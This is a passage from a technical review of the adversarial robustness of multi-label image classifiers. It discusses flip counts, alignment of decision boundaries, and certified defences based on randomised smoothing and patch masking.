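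A classifier can also have a low flip count because it ignores the image. These counts compare predictions with the true labels, and VOC2012 images have 1.39 true labels on average, so a classifier that never predicts any label is wrong on 1.39 of the 20 labels whatever the attacker does. This makes flip counts at the strongest penalties hard to interpret.

The comparison is also weak evidence against adversarial training. Yang and colleagues generated the training attacks with a standard software toolbox, but they don't state the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. Strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and theirs did not, which suggests that it was mild. Training against small perturbations is unlikely to help much against large ones.

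Later work has not settled the question. The 2021 follow-up compares several penalties but leaves out adversarial training. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* compares adversarially trained versions of CLIP with each other. It trains them on TinyImageNet, a single-label dataset, using 10-step attacks at 1/255, and tests them on MS-COCO using 100-step attacks at up to 4/255. Its own method, UCAT, had the best or joint-best balance between F1 on clean images and F1 on attacked images at 2/255 and 4/255. This F1 covers only each image's three highest-ranked labels, so it does not measure how many of the 80 labels flipped.

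*The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) applies adversarial training to a multi-label classifier of actions in pictures, but mainly to smooth the decision boundaries, because each training image has only one of its correct labels. No multi-label study since 2021 appears to have compared the nuclear-norm penalty with adversarial training whose strength is stated.

### Do aligned boundaries help the attacker?

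In 2021, Yang and colleagues examined how the labels' boundaries lie relative to each other. Let $w_j$ be the weight vector of label $j$ in a linear classifier, and let the loss be the sum of the hinge penalties $\max(0, 1 - y_j h_j)$, where $h_j$ is the label's score. An attack with L2 budget $\epsilon$ can then raise an image's loss by at most $\epsilon$ times

$$C_W = \max_{b \in \{0,1\}^m} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, y_j\, w_j \Big\|_2$$

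The switches $b_j$ determine which labels to attack. Every wrong label adds at least 1 to the loss, so the number of wrong labels is at most the loss.

Suppose there are 80 labels whose weight vectors all have length 1. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, $C_W$ is $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9. If all the vectors $y_j w_j$ are identical, it is 80. These angles also affect how many labels an attack can flip. If every boundary is at distance $d$ from the image, flipping $k$ labels with perpendicular boundaries takes a perturbation of length $d\sqrt{k}$, so a budget of $3d$ is enough to flip 9 labels, whereas a budget of $d$ is enough to flip all 80 if the boundaries are identical.

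The factor $y_j$ matters because, as with minimum-norm attacks, alignment helps only when the labels have to move in the same direction. Most labels are absent from a typical photograph, so alignment should usually help an attack that adds many of them.

Alignment also helps the defender. In the new bound, the gap in performance between training images and new ones grows with the information the learned weights contain about the training data. Yang and colleagues argue that aligned boundaries reduce the uncertainty in the weights, which narrows this gap. They conclude that learning which labels occur together makes a classifier more accurate on clean images but easier to attack.

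This is hard to reconcile with the advice to use low-rank weights, because a lower rank forces the weight vectors closer to parallel. At rank 1, all the boundaries are parallel. With 20 labels, the average squared cosine between weight vectors, counting each label paired with itself, is at least 1/3 at rank 3 but can be as low as 1/20 at full rank. If alignment helps the attacker, the nuclear-norm penalty probably reduces flips by shrinking the weights relative to the margins, despite the lower rank.

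To test the claim about alignment, the researchers built a score that needs no perturbation budget, the soft attackability estimator (SAE):

$$\phi(x) = \max_{b \in \{0,1\}^m} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, \frac{\nabla h_j(x)}{h_j(x)} \Big\|_2$$

In the SAE score, each label contributes a vector whose length is one divided by the approximate distance to its boundary. The score is high if many boundaries are close and a single perturbation can cross them together. Across the penalty weights tested on each of three datasets, SAE ranked the classifiers in the same order as the flip counts from GASE.

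They then added a version of this score to the training loss. The table gives the results for the stalking apps at an L2 budget of 0.05. Alignment is the average absolute cosine between the weight vectors of all pairs of labels, including each label paired with itself, so with 16 labels it cannot fall below 0.06.

| Penalty weight | Alignment | Clean F1 (micro / macro) | F1 under attack (micro / macro) |
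|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.40 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

When the boundaries are less aligned, the classifier does better under attack and worse on clean data, as the researchers predicted. Macro F1 on clean data falls by 0.20 and micro F1 by only 0.06, which means that most of the loss is on rare labels.

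The penalty in this experiment changes alignment and also pushes each boundary further away. A variant of the training that penalises each label separately and ignores alignment achieves between 42% and 60% of the full method's gain in micro F1 under attack, across three datasets with two budgets each. Roughly half of the benefit therefore does not require a penalty on alignment.

The gains on images are modest. On VOC2012, the full method raises micro F1 under attack from 0.49 to 0.61 at an L2 budget of 0.1, and from 0.20 to 0.30 at a budget of 1. The undefended network scores 0.83 on clean images. Colour values in these tests run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on van Thiel's scale, less than the smallest L2 budget he used.

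In Van Thiel's experiments, flipping half of the MS-COCO labels takes about six times as large a budget for Query2Label as for ASL. This contradicts the predicted pattern, because he found stronger relations between labels in Query2Label than in ASL trained on the same dataset, which should make Query2Label easier to attack. Query2Label is also the more accurate of the two, with a higher mAP on both datasets where he compared them.

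Alignment clearly cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two models, but it may still help an attacker when everything else is equal. Boundaries several times further away can easily outweigh its effect, and van Thiel's relations measure changes in confidence rather than angles between boundaries. The two models also differ in architecture and training.

Another pair of classifiers, ML-GCN and ML-LIW, fits the claim better. Of the two, only ML-GCN uses a graph of which labels occur together. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PGD made ML-GCN predict about 33 or more of the 81 NUS-WIDE labels in 88% of images, compared with 35% for ML-LIW. These networks differ in other ways too, so neither pair isolates the effect of alignment.

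### Guarantees from random noise

The flip counts in all these experiments come from attacks, so a defence may look good only because the attack missed perturbations that flip more labels. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the number of flips that holds for every perturbation within a given radius.

Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, presented what they describe as the first certified defence for multi-label classifiers. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image instead of the image itself:

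1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and repeat this to make 1,000 noisy copies.
2. Ask the original classifier for its $k'$ highest-ranked labels on each copy.
3. Estimate $p_i$, the probability that label $i$ is among those $k'$ labels.
4. Return the $k$ labels with the highest $p_i$.

The guarantee is possible because a small perturbation makes little difference to a very noisy image. If a perturbation has an L2 norm of at most $R$, a label's probability can fall no lower than

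$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - R/\sigma\big)$$

and can rise no higher than the same expression with a plus sign. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma$ and $R$ both at 0.5, a label at 0.9 can fall to 0.61 and a label at 0.1 can rise to 0.39, so no attack within the radius can reverse their order. A label at 0.7 could fall to 0.32, so its lead over the label at 0.1 would not be certain.

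To show that at least $e$ of the true labels stay in the list of $k$ labels, it is enough to prove that the $e$-th highest-ranked true label still outranks the $(k - e + 1)$-th highest-ranked false label. If fewer than $e$ true labels remained, the list would contain at least $k - e + 1$ false labels, all ranked above the $e$-th true label.

Bounding the labels' probabilities together gives a stronger guarantee than bounding each one separately, because one perturbation has to push out all the labels at once. Suppose $k'$ is 1, $k$ is 3, two true labels have probabilities of 0.45 each, and three false labels share the remaining 0.1 equally. Separate bounds allow either true label to fall to 0.13 and each false label to rise to 0.20, so they guarantee neither true label a place in the list. Joint bounds keep the true labels' total, which starts at 0.9, from falling below 0.61, so at least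 one true label has a probability of at least 0.305. They also limit the false labels' total to 0.39, so the lowest false label has a probability of at most 0.13. At least one true label must therefore stay in the list.

On VOC2007 at a radius of 0.5, this joint argument raises the share of true labels guaranteed to stay in the list from 48.8% to 66.4%. Of the three labels returned for each image, the share guaranteed to be true rises from 23.6% to 31.3%, or about 0.94 labels per image. Each image's guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies.

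### From a certificate to a maximum number of flips

If an image has $d$ true labels and the certificate guarantees that $e$ of them stay in the list, an attack can hide at most $d - e$ true labels and show at most $k - e$ false ones. The number of wrong labels is therefore at most

$$(d - e) + (k - e) = d + k - 2e$$

With two true labels and a list of three, the number of wrong labels is always 1, 3 or 5, depending on how many true labels are in the list. If the certificate guarantees that at least one true label stays in the list ($e = 1$), at most 3 of the 20 VOC labels can be wrong. If the best known attack within the same radius produces only 1 wrong label, the true maximum is at least 1, so it is either 1 or 3.

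The theorem holds for any chosen set of labels, not only the true ones. If the defender uses the labels that the smoothed classifier returns for the clean image, the certificate limits the number of flips, as van Thiel counts them. At least $e$ of those $k$ labels remain, so an attack can remove at most $k - e$ and add the same number, for a total of at most $2(k - e)$ flips.

Much of this limit comes from the classifier returning a fixed number of labels. Even without a certificate, if an image has two true labels and the classifier returns three, at most five labels can be wrong (two missed and three falsely added). Jia and colleagues return ten labels for MS-COCO, so an attack can flip at most 20 of the 80 by replacing all ten.

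The certified radius is also very small compared with the budgets in van Thiel's main experiments. At his image size, a radius of 0.5 covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to a size of about 0.0006 (0.5/776), or a sixth of a grey level. Covering a budget of 8/255 would require a radius of about 24.

More noise allows a larger radius, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. Jia and colleagues trained their ASL classifiers on noisy images to improve predictions under noise, but still found that more noise reduces precision and recall when there is no attack. It also makes both fall more slowly as the radius grows. Returning more labels has a similar effect on precision.

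*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) studies the same problem for other classifiers with many outputs. It considers an attacker who uses one perturbed input to change as many predictions as possible, and certifies a limit on the number of changes instead of constructing an attack. Certifying each prediction separately gives a valid but often pessimistic limit. In the earlier two-pixel example with a budget of 0.6, that limit would be two flips, although only one is possible.

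Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, count the predictions that are guaranteed to stay stable at the same time. On the Citeseer dataset, certifying predictions together raised the average number of feature changes covered from 7 to 351. Their classifiers label the nodes of a graph, where a change affects only nearby nodes. The approach is less applicable to image labels, because a logit can depend on the whole image.

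### A budget on area

An attacker who puts a printed sticker in front of a camera can completely change the pixels it covers, but no others. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, certify multi-label classifiers against such patches. In their main tests, the patch can contain anything and covers about 2% of the image, which is a square about 63 pixels wide in a 448-by-448 image.

PatchDEMUX treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and protects it with PatchCleanser, an existing single-label defence. PatchCleanser classifies copies of the image with different regions masked, chosen so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. If the defence certifies a label, no patch of the assumed size can make that prediction wrong. Every label without a certificate counts as a possible error.

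A refinement of certifying each label separately uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide "dog" and "bicycle", while hiding "people" would take a patch near the top. Separate certificates would guarantee none of the three labels, even though one patch can hide at most two of them.

The table gives a vision transformer's average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The last column is the guaranteed score under any patch attack, including the refinement.

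| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| VOC2007 | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The next table converts these scores into a maximum number of wrong labels for MS-COCO, assuming 2.9 true labels per image and using the certificates without the refinement. Each row corresponds to a different confidence threshold.

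| Guaranteed recall | Guaranteed precision | Missing true labels, at most | False labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.4% | 2.18 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 22.7% | 0.73 | 7.42 |

At the middle threshold, no patch can make more than about 2.8 of the 80 labels wrong on average. This is only slightly better than a classifier that never predicts any label, which would be wrong on 2.9, but the guarantee is useful because half of the true labels stay in the prediction. Lowering the threshold protects more true labels but lets a patch add more false ones.

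The classifier also matters. The vision transformer, apparently a version of Query2Label, did better than the convolutional network that Ben-Baruch and colleagues trained with the asymmetric loss. Jacob and colleagues suggest that small objects limit the guarantee on MS-COCO, because a mask meant to hide the patch can also hide the object. Larger patches need larger masks, and the guaranteed average precision drops close to zero for a patch that covers 32% of the image.
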